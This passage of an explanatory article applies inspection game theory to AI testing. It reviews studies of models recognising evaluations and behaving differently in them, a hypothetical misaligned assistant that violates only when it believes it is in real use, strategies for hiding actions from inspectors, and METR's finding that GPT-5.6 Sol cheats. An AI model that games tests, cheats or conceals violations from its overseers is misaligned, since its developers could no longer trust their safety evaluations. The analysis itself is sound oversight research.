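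The developer could also leave the system's memory intact and draw the number of tests at random. This works as well as imperfect recall if the developer is bound to run the number of tests drawn. Otherwise the tests are worthless, because a misaligned system violates at the last point where release is possible. A developer that expects this refuses to release it there, so an earlier point becomes the last one and the argument repeats.

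Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests also screen out misaligned systems when clues are unreliable, provided every clue that occurs in real use keeps occurring in tests. If R = 1 and the system correctly identifies 99% of tests and 90% of real uses, about 10 of 1,000 tests look real to it, and it passes only about once in 700 tries. The proof does not hold if some clues occur only in real use. With R = 4, a system that is certain of being in real use at least 20% of the time can comply on all other tasks and still gain overall, so no number of tests screens it out.

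These proofs also assume that the developer recognises every violation in a test, that the system's aims concern only real use, and that the system knows the rules of the game. Chen and colleagues doubt that the first assumption holds for the most valuable work, which may involve long plans that are hard to judge and simulate. The proofs also leave out what happens after a failed test. The prospect of failing might deter a system less if it expected the developer to release a different system with similar aims later.

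*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers systems that developers test in several kinds of work, such as essays, code and emotional support. A system might always behave well in one kind of work so that it can misbehave in another after release. A clean record in one area is therefore weak evidence about conduct in the others.

### How well current systems recognise tests

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness by asking a system to classify transcripts as tests or real use, by searching its reasoning for statements that it suspects a test, and by comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour elsewhere.

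In 2025, Needham and others ran the first systematic study of how well models classify transcripts as tests or real use, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 means guessing. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where an AI agent uses tools.

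Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. They also found that small choices of method can reorder the ranking. Questions chosen to suit one model lowered others' scores by up to 0.08, and conversations written by Claude models looked more real to every judge. They treat a model's ability to identify tests when asked as an upper limit on its ability to notice them unprompted, because a model that cannot tell when asked is unlikely to notice on its own. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

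These scores average over all transcripts, so they can't be used to tell which row of the earlier table applies. For that, a developer would need to know how often real use contains a sign that no test contains.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that are easier to apply. This OpenAI study compared ordinary tests of GPT-5.2 with real ChatGPT conversations. Separate copies of the model classified the transcripts, and monitors searched the model's reasoning for stated suspicion and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about the oversight process. One group of tests and the method for finding stated suspicion came from a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI on models' tendency to scheme.

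| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Stated suspicion (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming (alignment tests only) | 62–76% | 0.12% |

They also simulated deployment by cutting off old conversations after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. In this simulation, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

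In the evaluation game with u = 0, if the assistant recognised 98.9% of tests, only about 11 of its 1,000 tests would look real to it. It would still pass 37% of the time, but would then violate about 860 times instead of 10. With the simulated conversations, at most about 14% of which look like tests, it would violate about 11 times. This assumes that the assistant's mistakes are independent and that it can tell tests from real use as well as the classifier, which saw the whole transcript.

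The UK AI Security Institute separately tested two ways a model might recognise a test, by its simulated environment and by its scenario. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, recorded their colleagues' real sessions with the coding tool Claude Code and replayed the same tasks in a simulated environment. Shown one real and one simulated session, most models did worse than chance at picking the simulated one. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could still tell that scenarios offering a chance to sabotage safety research were tests, often because the stakes were unusually high.

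If the task itself makes an AI system suspect a test, better simulation does not remove the suspicion. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion does no harm if real use contains the same tasks, because it would then arise there too and, in the game's terms, would not be a clue. At present, developers rarely give AI systems such tasks in real use.

The institute also counted how often each model mentioned that these scenarios might be tests. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively. GPT-5 never did so, but the institute could not see its reasoning.

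How often a model says it suspects a test is a lower limit on how often it recognises one, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. The rate of stated suspicion can also change quickly. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them and credits the finding to the lab Neo Research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam voiced suspicion about as often in most safety tests as in real use, except in tests where users try to talk the model out of its rules, which it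 sometimes said it suspected were tests.

### Whether systems behave differently in tests

A system's recognition of a test misleads the developer only if it changes what the system does. In some laboratory experiments that Li and colleagues cite, researchers altered the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour shifted. This is good evidence that recognition can affect behaviour, but little evidence of how much it does so in ordinary testing.

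Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a comparison that the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They ran six models on a test of whether a model respects warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57 to 84% of test cases and in 5 to 24% of real ones. All six did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in real use.

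The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Those that correctly inferred that they should respect warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The match between test cases and real cases is only approximate, and six models are a small sample. Still, the models seem to have been trying to pass the test but misunderstood its purpose, so they don't look like the misaligned assistant in the game.

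A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) points the other way. Two Anthropic models were given a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A developer who relied on openly labelled tests would have badly underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating. These figures come from one environment, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The experiment also measured how models respond when told about a test, which may differ from how they respond when they work it out themselves.

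### Whether realistic tests can keep pace

The simulated conversations give some grounds for optimism, as does progress on harder cases such as coding agents. These agents may call hundreds of tools, and a simulator has to invent a plausible result for each call. Williams and colleagues gave their simulator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access. A judge based on GPT-5.4, shown one real and one simulated continuation, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these aids.

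*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Gemini agents in which making environments more realistic and reducing nudges towards misbehaviour cut measured sabotage to nearly zero. If the agents had been hiding sabotage in tests they recognised, more realism should have increased measured sabotage. However, the reduction in nudges may explain part of the drop.

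The main argument against the optimists is that, by OpenAI's own assessment as reported by Infobae, each generation of models also detects tests more easily, so an environment that seemed real to one may look artificial to the next. The judge in the tool experiment was based on GPT-5.4, which is older than the model under test, GPT-5.5, so a tie doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would be fooled.

Kovařík and colleagues expect more capable AI to help both with building realistic tests and with spotting them, and they don't claim to know which ability will improve faster. They regard the view that developers can always make tests indistinguishable from reality as speculation about future methods. They also find the evidence inconclusive for the opposite view, that testing will become useless against far more capable systems.

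They also warn that a result about the model may not hold in reality. In the game with indistinguishable tests, a company can make the harm as small as it likes by adding tests. A real company that relied on this would be wrong to feel safe if its system could do harm that the tests couldn't detect, or if the system was sometimes certain it was in real use. Likewise, the figures of 860 and 11 violations above describe a strategic misaligned assistant, which no measurement has shown to exist.

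Replaying real conversations works best for common behaviour. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and most predictions were within a factor of five. The worst was off by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million, and that old conversations may not reveal risks from a new model's new abilities. Developers need purpose-built tests for those risks, and the sabotage scenarios at the UK institute suggest that models recognise such tests most easily.

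## When the inspectee has actions the inspector has not modelled

In nearly every game so far, the inspector has known the possible violations, even if it misjudged their value to the inspectee or how well the inspectee could predict inspections. Now suppose the inspectee in the running example has another way to violate, which the inspector has never considered. This unmodelled violation also gains the inspectee 1 and does harm of 10, but an inspection finds it with probability d′ instead of d.

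By the threshold formula of the basic game, the rate that deters it is 20% divided by d′, which exceeds 100% once d′ falls below

b / (b + L),

or 20% in the example. Below that point, no inspection rate deters the inspectee.

| Chance that an inspection finds the violation (d′) | Lowest rate that deters it | Harm per round at the announced rate of 25% | Most harm per round under constant inspection |
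|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 27% | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 40% | 8.75 | 5 |
| 20% | 100% | 9.5 | 8 |
| 10% | none | 9.75 | 9 |
| 0% | none | 10 | 10 |

The announced rate no longer deters the inspectee if d′ is below 80%. At d′ = 0, the loss bound (1 − qd′)H is the full harm of 10 at every inspection rate. Constant inspection, the inspector's maximin strategy, seemed to limit its loss to 1. If the violation is undetectable, the inspector loses 11 by always inspecting, one more than if it never inspected.

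A severe enough penalty can deter any violation that inspections sometimes find, but not one that they never find. Raising L from 4 to 99, for example, lowers the smallest d′ at which deterrence is possible from 20% to 1%. The unmodelled violation may also be more profitable than those on the list. If the inspectee gains 20 from it and L is still 4, deterrence requires a d′ of at least 83%.

An inspector that doubted its estimate of d could prepare for a lower value, just as the inspector unsure of b inspected more often, but an inspector that has never thought of the violation has no such doubt. Game theorists call this unawareness, meaning that the possibility is missing from the inspector's model rather than included with a low probability. The company that tested a coding assistant was better placed because it at least knew that the assistant might have a "pretend" option.

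### A coin game with one extra move

A coin game shows how a correct calculation can fail in this way. Meyer's *Quantum Strategies* (1999) describes a contest between Captain Picard, a starship commander from the television series *Star Trek*, and Q, a being with unusual powers. Picard puts a coin in a box, heads up. Then Q, Picard and Q again, in that order, either flip the coin or leave it alone, without seeing it. Q wins if the coin shows heads when they open the box, and Picard wins if it shows tails.

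The coin ends up tails if the total number of flips is odd. If Picard flips at random half the time, the total is odd half the time whatever Q does, so Picard has an even chance of winning. He concludes that Q's second turn gives Q no advantage. He agrees to play and loses ten games in a row. With an even chance in each game, that would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

Q wins by treating the coin as a quantum object. The state of such a coin is a pair of numbers, one for heads and one for tails, whose squares add up to 1. The squares are the chances of seeing heads or tails when the box opens, so a coin that is certain to show heads has the state (1, 0). Flipping the coin swaps the two numbers. Q also has a move that changes (a, b) into

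((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

Q makes this move on both of his turns. The first time, it turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which gives the coin an even chance of showing heads. If Picard flips the coin, he swaps two equal numbers, so nothing changes. Q's second move then turns (0.71, 0.71) back into (1, 0), so the coin is certain to show heads.

| Picard's move | State after Q's first turn | State after Picard's turn | State after Q's second turn |
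|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coin alone | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0), heads |
| Flips it | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0), heads |
| Reverses the sign of the second number | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1), tails |

Q could not do this with an ordinary coin. A random flip would also give it an even chance of showing heads, but one side would already be up and Q would not know which. The last row of the table contains a quantum move that would beat Q, but Picard doesn't know it exists.

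Meyer also shows that if the game ended after Picard's turn, random flipping would give him an even chance against any quantum move Q made first. Q needs both the extra move and the second turn to do better. The second turn looked worthless to Picard when he considered only ordinary flips. An inspector can make the same mistake by granting the inspectee a permission because no violation on its list uses that permission.

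Picard's calculation is correct, but a maximin guarantee covers only the worst case among the listed actions, and Q's move was not on the list. The example is artificial because a real penny cannot hold such a state, although Meyer points out that trapped ions and some other physical systems can. Still, it shows that adding a single action to the opponent's set can turn an even chance into a certain loss.

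### When the classical player wins

The extra move is not an advantage in every version of the game. *Do quantum strategies always win?* (Anand and Benjamin, 2014) describes a version in which the players share a pair of entangled particles and each player can act on only one of them. The particles' measurement results are linked in a way that cannot be captured by describing each particle separately. The quantum player wins if the pair is still fully entangled at the end, the classical player wins if the entanglement has vanished, and anything in between is a draw. If the classical player always flips or never flips, the quantum player wins. If the classical player flips with probability one half, the entanglement vanishes and the classical player wins, whatever the quantum player does.

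This does not reverse Meyer's result, because the quantum player now has to preserve something that random flips destroy. A defence designed without knowledge of an opponent's extra move may still work against it, but only by luck, and the defender can't tell in advance whether it will.

A player can also lose by underestimating which moves the opponent knows. Frackiewicz (2018), in *Quantum Penny Flip game with unawareness*, analyses a version of the original game in which Picard can also make the sign-reversing move. If both players know this, the game is fair again, and Picard's best strategy is to flip half the time and reverse the sign half the time. But suppose Q believes Picard knows only the ordinary moves, and Picard knows Q believes this. Q then plays his usual strategy, Picard reverses the sign, and Q loses every time.

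An inspector that discovers an unmodelled violation can therefore either announce that it can detect the violation or keep quiet. Suppose that, in the running example, its inspections now always detect the violation. If it announces this, the 25% inspection rate deters the violation at once. If it keeps quiet, the inspectee continues to violate and does 10 points of harm on each uninspected day, with an average of three such days before the inspector catches it. Catching it proves that the inspectee violates when it thinks it is safe, which may justify the 30 points of harm if the inspector can then retrain or replace the inspectee.

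### When each player sees a different game

Game theorists usually handle facts a player does not know by listing the possibilities and giving each a probability, as the inspector did with the types b = 1 and b = 3. Halpern and Rêgo (2007) point out in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* that this technique assumes the players are aware of every move in the game. They give the example of a war in which one side has technology the other has never imagined.

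Halpern and Rêgo describe such a situation with several games. One is the game actually being played, and the others are the games that players believe they are playing, or believe that others believe they are playing. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy for every game it might take to be the true one, and each strategy is a best response in its game. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

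In their example, player A can end the game, which gives both players 1, or hand the move to player B. B then chooses between an option that gives A 2 and B 3 and one that gives A 0 and B 2. A should hand over the move, because B will prefer 3 to 2. If A doesn't know that B's better option exists, A expects to get 0 from handing over the move and so ends the game. Not knowing about an action makes A too cautious, whereas it makes the inspector in the inspection game too trusting.

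A's choice also depends on what it thinks B knows. Even if both players know every move, A ends the game if it thinks there is more than an even chance that B has overlooked the better option. A player's actions can also make others aware of new options, as when investors notice an unusual strategy and copy it. Similarly, an inspector that publishes a detailed list of what it checks may alert the inspectee to actions it had not considered.

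In the inspection game with an undetectable violation, the theory predicts a stable outcome in which the inspector loses 10.25 per round. The inspector announces a rate of 25%, which is a good plan in the game as it understands it. The inspectee uses the unmodelled violation every time, which is its best plan in the game as it understands it. Neither has a reason to change. The equilibrium predicts the inspector's loss but does not show how to avoid it.

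Unawareness also weakens commitment, which was the inspector's main advantage in the basic game. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) considers a player that makes its threats credible by writing a program to play for it and then walking away. A player that may learn of new moves can't do this, because it would have to rewrite the program, and an opponent that expects a rewrite has less reason to believe the threats. If an inspector binds itself to a fixed plan, it cannot respond to a newly discovered kind of violation, but if it reserves the right to change the plan, it has to persuade the inspectee that it will do so only for genuine discoveries.

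Halpern and Rêgo also model a player that knows its opponent may have moves it hasn't thought of. The player's version of the game represents these with a "virtual move" for the opponent. Since the player doesn't know what would happen after that move, it estimates how good or bad the result would be. They compare this to a chess program, which looks a certain number of moves ahead and then scores the position. In the war example, a side that suspects the enemy has an unknown weapon may become more willing to make peace.

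The placeholder makes the inspector cautious but gives it no information. It may stand for a move that doesn't exist, and what follows it in the inspector's model may be unrelated to what would really happen.

### How play reveals missing actions

An inspector can learn of an action she has not modelled when the inspectee takes it. *Self-Confirming Games* (Schipper 2017) gives an example in which player 1 either does a job herself or delegates it to player 2. Player 2 has three actions, but player 1 knows of only two, and delegating is better for her than doing the job herself if he takes either of those. She delegates, and player 2 takes the third action, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her 0. Now that she knows about the third action, she does the job herself the next time.

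Schipper argues that the first round cannot be an equilibrium in the usual sense of a stable pattern of behaviour, because playing it changes what player 1 knows. He calls a game self-confirming if playing it leads to no further discoveries, and proves that every process of discovery eventually arrives at such a game. The proof assumes that there are finitely many things to discover.

However, players discover only what the moves made in play reveal, so they can reach a self-confirming game while some are still unaware of part of the true game. The same starting point may also lead to different final games, depending on how the players behave.

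In the running example, the inspector needs to see harm on a day when it inspected and found nothing to discover the missing action. Suppose the inspectee uses an undetectable violation every day, and the inspector learns of the harm each evening. On an uninspected day, the inspector can blame an ordinary violation and conclude that it underestimated b. It would naturally respond by inspecting more often, which does not stop the violation. On an inspected day, harm of 10 with nothing found is impossible in the inspector's model, because inspections never miss a listed violation. At an inspection rate of 25%, the first such day is on average the fourth, when total harm reaches about 40.

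If inspections miss one listed violation in ten, a single such day could be an ordinary miss. If the inspectee were committing the listed violation, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 1,000. Picard's ten losses are similar evidence that his model is wrong, but he can't tell from them what Q is doing. He concludes that Q is cheating.

If the harm never reaches the inspector, or looks like an accident, the inspector has no reason to change its model. Schipper's framework rules out some of these cases by assuming that each player knows its own payoff when the game ends. This is a strong assumption for an inspector, because a file stays in place when someone steals a copy, and a hidden flaw in a program may do no damage for years.

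Schipper's players also do not try to prevent discoveries, because each plays sensibly only within the current round. An inspectee that knows about its secret action could plan further ahead. Suppose that player 2 earns 5 per round from an ordinary action and nothing when player 1 does the job herself. Over ten rounds, he earns 10 in total if he uses the secret action in the first round and 55 if he saves it for the last. The inspector may therefore learn of the most valuable secret actions only when the inspectee no longer minds revealing them.

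### Strategies the inspector could not have imagined

A more capable inspectee may have actions that the inspector couldn't have thought of even with plenty of time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, calls a system cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use, usually because it is smarter than they are. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website to which he was the main contributor, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as its example. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making the same moves.

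Deep Blue is hard to predict, but the rules of chess list every move it can make. A loss bound that covers all those moves would hold however well it played. Halpern and Rêgo note, however, that chess players know all the moves but not all their consequences. An inspector could likewise list "sends an email" as a harmless action because it doesn't see what a particular email would set off.

A less competent program can still surprise people because, as Arbital notes, it may search possibilities that people find hard to handle. An inspectee's capability is therefore an imperfect guide to whether it has actions the inspector has not modelled.

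Strong cognitive uncontainability is a more serious problem. Here the system uses facts that people don't know, so they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. An example on Arbital is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand a plan to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, but would not know enough to see from a sketch why an air conditioner works.

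In the inspection game, this difference affects d′. An inspector that had not thought of a violation may still recognise it on sight, so an inspection could find it fairly often. If the inspector would not recognise the violation even when looking at it, d′ is close to 0 however thorough the inspection. For example, complete records of everything an AI system does would not help an inspector that could not tell which entries were harmful.

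Arbital concedes that this depends on the domain. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for people to play perfectly, so even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But this holds only while the system is confined to the game. If it could use its circuits as a radio transmitter, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would have actions beyond the game's legal moves. The example is far-fetched, but every computer is part of the physical world, and a list of legal moves describes only what the designers meant to allow.

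### The argument that smarter systems are unpredictable

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, is unpredictable. He means that people cannot predict precisely and consistently which actions it will take to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence.

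The argument's inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system is weak. Someone with a copy of the system could predict its decisions by running the copy, without becoming any smarter, as in the games where one player simulates the other. So the argument rules out, at most, predicting the system by unaided thought. Yampolskiy cites in support a computer science result that nobody can predict some complex programs without running them, but this also leaves open prediction by running a copy.

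The contradiction also requires the person to predict every decision, or at least the ones that make the system smarter. In a tic-tac-toe position with only one move that avoids defeat, a child can predict the move of a superintelligence that wants to avoid losing. The argument therefore doesn't show that any particular decision is unpredictable, and the decision to violate might be easy to foresee.

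Yampolskiy limits the claim. He accepts that people can make statistical predictions that beat chance, and that they may foresee the outcome without foreseeing the steps. Deep Blue's developers, for example, did not know its next move but could expect it to try to win. He also quotes people who think much more is predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that competing advanced systems would follow some patterns of economic rationality, and that their values would largely determine what the world looked like. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics exclude some possibilities.

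Yampolskiy's result matters less to an inspector than it first seems, because neither guarantee in the basic game requires the inspector to predict what the inspectee will do on a given day. An action missing from the inspector's list would undermine the guarantees, but the argument doesn't establish that one exists. Deep Blue, for example, was as unpredictable as Yampolskiy describes and had no unlisted moves.

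Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe because it is unpredictable. His proof does not establish this, because a system whose every available action is harmless would be safe even if nobody could predict which one it would choose. In practice, it is hard to show that every available action is harmless.

### Shortening the list

One reply to uncontainability is to restrict the inspectee to a domain narrow enough that the inspector can list everything it could do. In Engels and colleagues' counting game, for example, a smarter opponent has no advantage over an overseer that knows the winning strategy.

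Most useful tasks have too many possible actions for the inspector to list. A system that only answers 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million possible sets of answers, which a computer can list, but a system that writes ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs. The inspector has to sort these into groups, such as "harmless reply" or "insecure code", and estimate one detection probability for each group. Suppose the inspector tests its inspections on 100 kinds of insecure code, detects 90 of them, and records d = 90%. An inspectee that knows which ten kinds the inspections miss uses only those, and faces a detection probability of zero. So an action can be unmodelled even when the inspector has listed the group it belongs to.

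Known limits help the inspector more in some domains than in others. Yampolskiy quotes the objection that chemists understand their subject well enough to say that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is at the other extreme, because it is complicated and past discoveries about how to exploit it have often been surprising. Even the system that answers 20 questions is hard to contain if people act on its answers, since the inspector would also have to list the effects on those people.

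Narrowing the domain, where possible, is the most reliable of the replies because it makes the inspector's list of possible actions complete. The inspector gives up whatever a freer system could have done, and the approach depends on the physical barriers holding. An inspector can also wrongly believe that the domain is narrow, as Picard did.

### Holding something in reserve

An inspector that can't complete its list can use Halpern and Rêgo's virtual move to allow for what is missing. Suppose that the inspectee's work is worth 3 per round to the inspector and inspections at 25% cost 0.25. The inspector thinks there is a probability r that the inspectee has an undetectable violation and uses it every time, with harm of 10. Letting the inspectee work is then worth

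3 − 0.25 − 10r,

which is positive if r is below 27.5%. If the harm could be 1,000, r has to be below 0.275%.

Inspections cannot find the violation, so the inspection rate enters this calculation only as a cost. The reserve therefore affects whether the inspector should let the inspectee act at all and how much to entrust to it, but not how often to inspect. This is useful because an inspector that thinks only about inspection rates might never consider the first two questions. But the answers depend on r and on the size of the harm, and the inspector has no good way to estimate either for an action it hasn't thought of. Two careful inspectors could choose values of r that differ by a factor of a hundred, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

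The inspector could also set aside part of its budget for open-ended inspections that look for anything strange. In the running example, these restore deterrence only if they find at least 20% of unlisted violations and the inspectee expects them to. An inspectee that knows its own method can judge the chance of detection better than the inspector can.

### Searching for missing actions

The inspector can also look for missing actions before the inspectee uses them, by using a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. The inspector adds each method the team finds to its list, so the model grows as it does in Schipper's games, but without the harm of the inspectee using the method first.

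The inspector can estimate how many methods remain undiscovered with a technique that biologists use to count the fish in a lake. Suppose two red teams work separately and each finds 20 methods, ten of which both teams find. The second team found half of the first team's methods, so it probably found about half of all the methods, which puts the total at about 40. The teams found 30 different methods between them, so about ten remain.

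This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every method is equally easy to find. If both teams think alike, they find the same methods and the estimate is too low. Methods that neither team could have found do not affect the estimate, which would still be ten if the inspectee had 1,000 of them.

A developer could reduce this gap by using a copy of the AI system as the red team, since the copy has the same abilities as the inspectee. But if the system's aims conflict with the developer's, the copy has a reason to report minor weaknesses and hide the most serious ones, like the poacher that hid its type. A different system of similar ability would have less reason to hide them, unless it shared the inspectee's aims.

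The developer would also have to understand the red team's report. If it doesn't, the red team can still demonstrate the method, just as a person from the 11th century who learned nothing from a sketch of an air conditioner would notice the cold air from a working one. The method must have an effect that the developer can observe in a safe setting. The inspector can then watch for that effect, but it may not recognise a variant of the method that produces a different one.

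## Cases where violations fell outside the inspectors' model

Nuclear inspectors, emissions regulators and AI developers have all learned of violations they had not modelled only after the violations happened, usually from a source other than their own inspections.

### Undeclared uranium in Iraq

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Until the early 1990s, the agency concentrated on the nuclear material and sites that a state had declared. Its inspectors looked for diversion, in which a state uses declared material for weapons. A state that enriched other uranium at a site it had never declared could pass every inspection, and more frequent visits to the declared sites would not have revealed the violation.

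Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but had an undeclared nuclear weapons programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, annual inspections of declared facilities had left it "virtually undetected". Inspectors gained much wider access after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA reported that year that, at the end of their second inspection, they concluded that Iraq had been pursuing an undeclared programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Iraqi staff had removed material after the chief inspector ordered them to leave everything in place, and photographs strongly suggested that it came from enrichment work.

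Other observers had also underestimated Iraq's programme. Hirsch (2004) notes that pre-war estimates put Iraq at least four or five years away from producing enough material for a bomb. In 1992 the IAEA recalled that before the war it had no hard information, only press speculation. National governments held what little more information there was, and after the war they passed on edited versions. These leads pointed to enrichment by centrifuge, so the inspectors looked for a centrifuge programme. Iraq had one, but the second inspection exposed its electromagnetic enrichment programme.

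Even after inspectors know that a violation exists, they may need years to learn its extent. Iraq revised its declaration in July 1991 but, according to IAEA findings republished by the Federation of American Scientists, continued to deny the purpose of its weapons centre at Al Atheer and the true location of its centrifuge work. In August 1995, Iraqi officials finally clarified to an IAEA delegation that they had also started a crash programme shortly after invading Kuwait in 1990. The crash programme could have produced enough material for a bomb sooner than Iraq's own enrichment plants if the Iraqis had solved the technical problems.

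The IAEA responded by trying to improve its chances of detecting undeclared work of any kind, rather than by adding electromagnetic enrichment to the list of things to look for. The effort was called Programme 93+2, and a 1997 IAEA document on it lists more information, wider physical access and environmental sampling, which means testing swabs and other samples for traces of nuclear work. Different enrichment methods can leave similar traces, so sampling gives an inspector some chance of finding a method it has not thought of. In the inspection game, sampling raises d′ above zero even though the list remains incomplete.

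The agency already had some of these powers. According to a text published by the Acronym Institute, they included special inspections and environmental sampling, and using them more fully could have improved the system. For the rest, the IAEA needed new authority, and a committee of member states met 55 times to negotiate it. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, the agency's board approved a model agreement in May 1997 that states can add to their existing ones. States that adopt it declare more of their nuclear-related activities and give inspectors more access. When both agreements are fully in force, the IAEA expects to be able to draw conclusions about the absence of undeclared material, as well as about whether declared material has stayed where it should. But the protocol is voluntary, so a state that plans a secret programme can decline to sign it.

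### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, on a driving cycle that every manufacturer knew. These tests could find a car whose emission controls were too weak, but not one that ran its controls differently outside the laboratory.

Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice of violation, in which the agency listed the inputs the software used to detect a test. They included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air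 pressure, all of which closely tracked the official test procedure.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit. The BMW's result made it hard to attribute the other cars' excess emissions to road driving in general.

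The engineers' analysis dates from 2014. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, it led the EPA and the California regulator to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 when the agencies demanded an explanation. The EPA's notice of 18 September covered model years 2009 to 2015. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that about 482,000 affected cars had been sold since 2008. So the software had been in use for about six years before anyone outside the company had the measurements that exposed it, and about seven before the company confessed.

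Regulators knew that this kind of cheating was possible, since US law already banned such software as a "defeat device", but their tests had almost no chance of detecting it. The EPA tested only a few dozen cars in use each year. Testing thousands in the same way would not have helped, because the software recognised the test. More tests likewise do not help a developer whose AI system recognises all of them.

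Within days, the EPA sent manufacturers a letter announcing additional evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. These evaluations make cheating harder as long as manufacturers cannot predict the test conditions.

### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

An AI model can sometimes pass a task without having the ability that the task should measure. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR already checked for cheating, meaning exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from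 GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR counts a detected cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

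Even the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is not a safe lower limit. If the model also cheated in ways that METR did not detect, those runs count as successes in every row, and the figure is too high. If it cheated on tasks that it could have solved honestly, the figure is too low. To settle on a figure, METR would have to know what the model would have done without cheating.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

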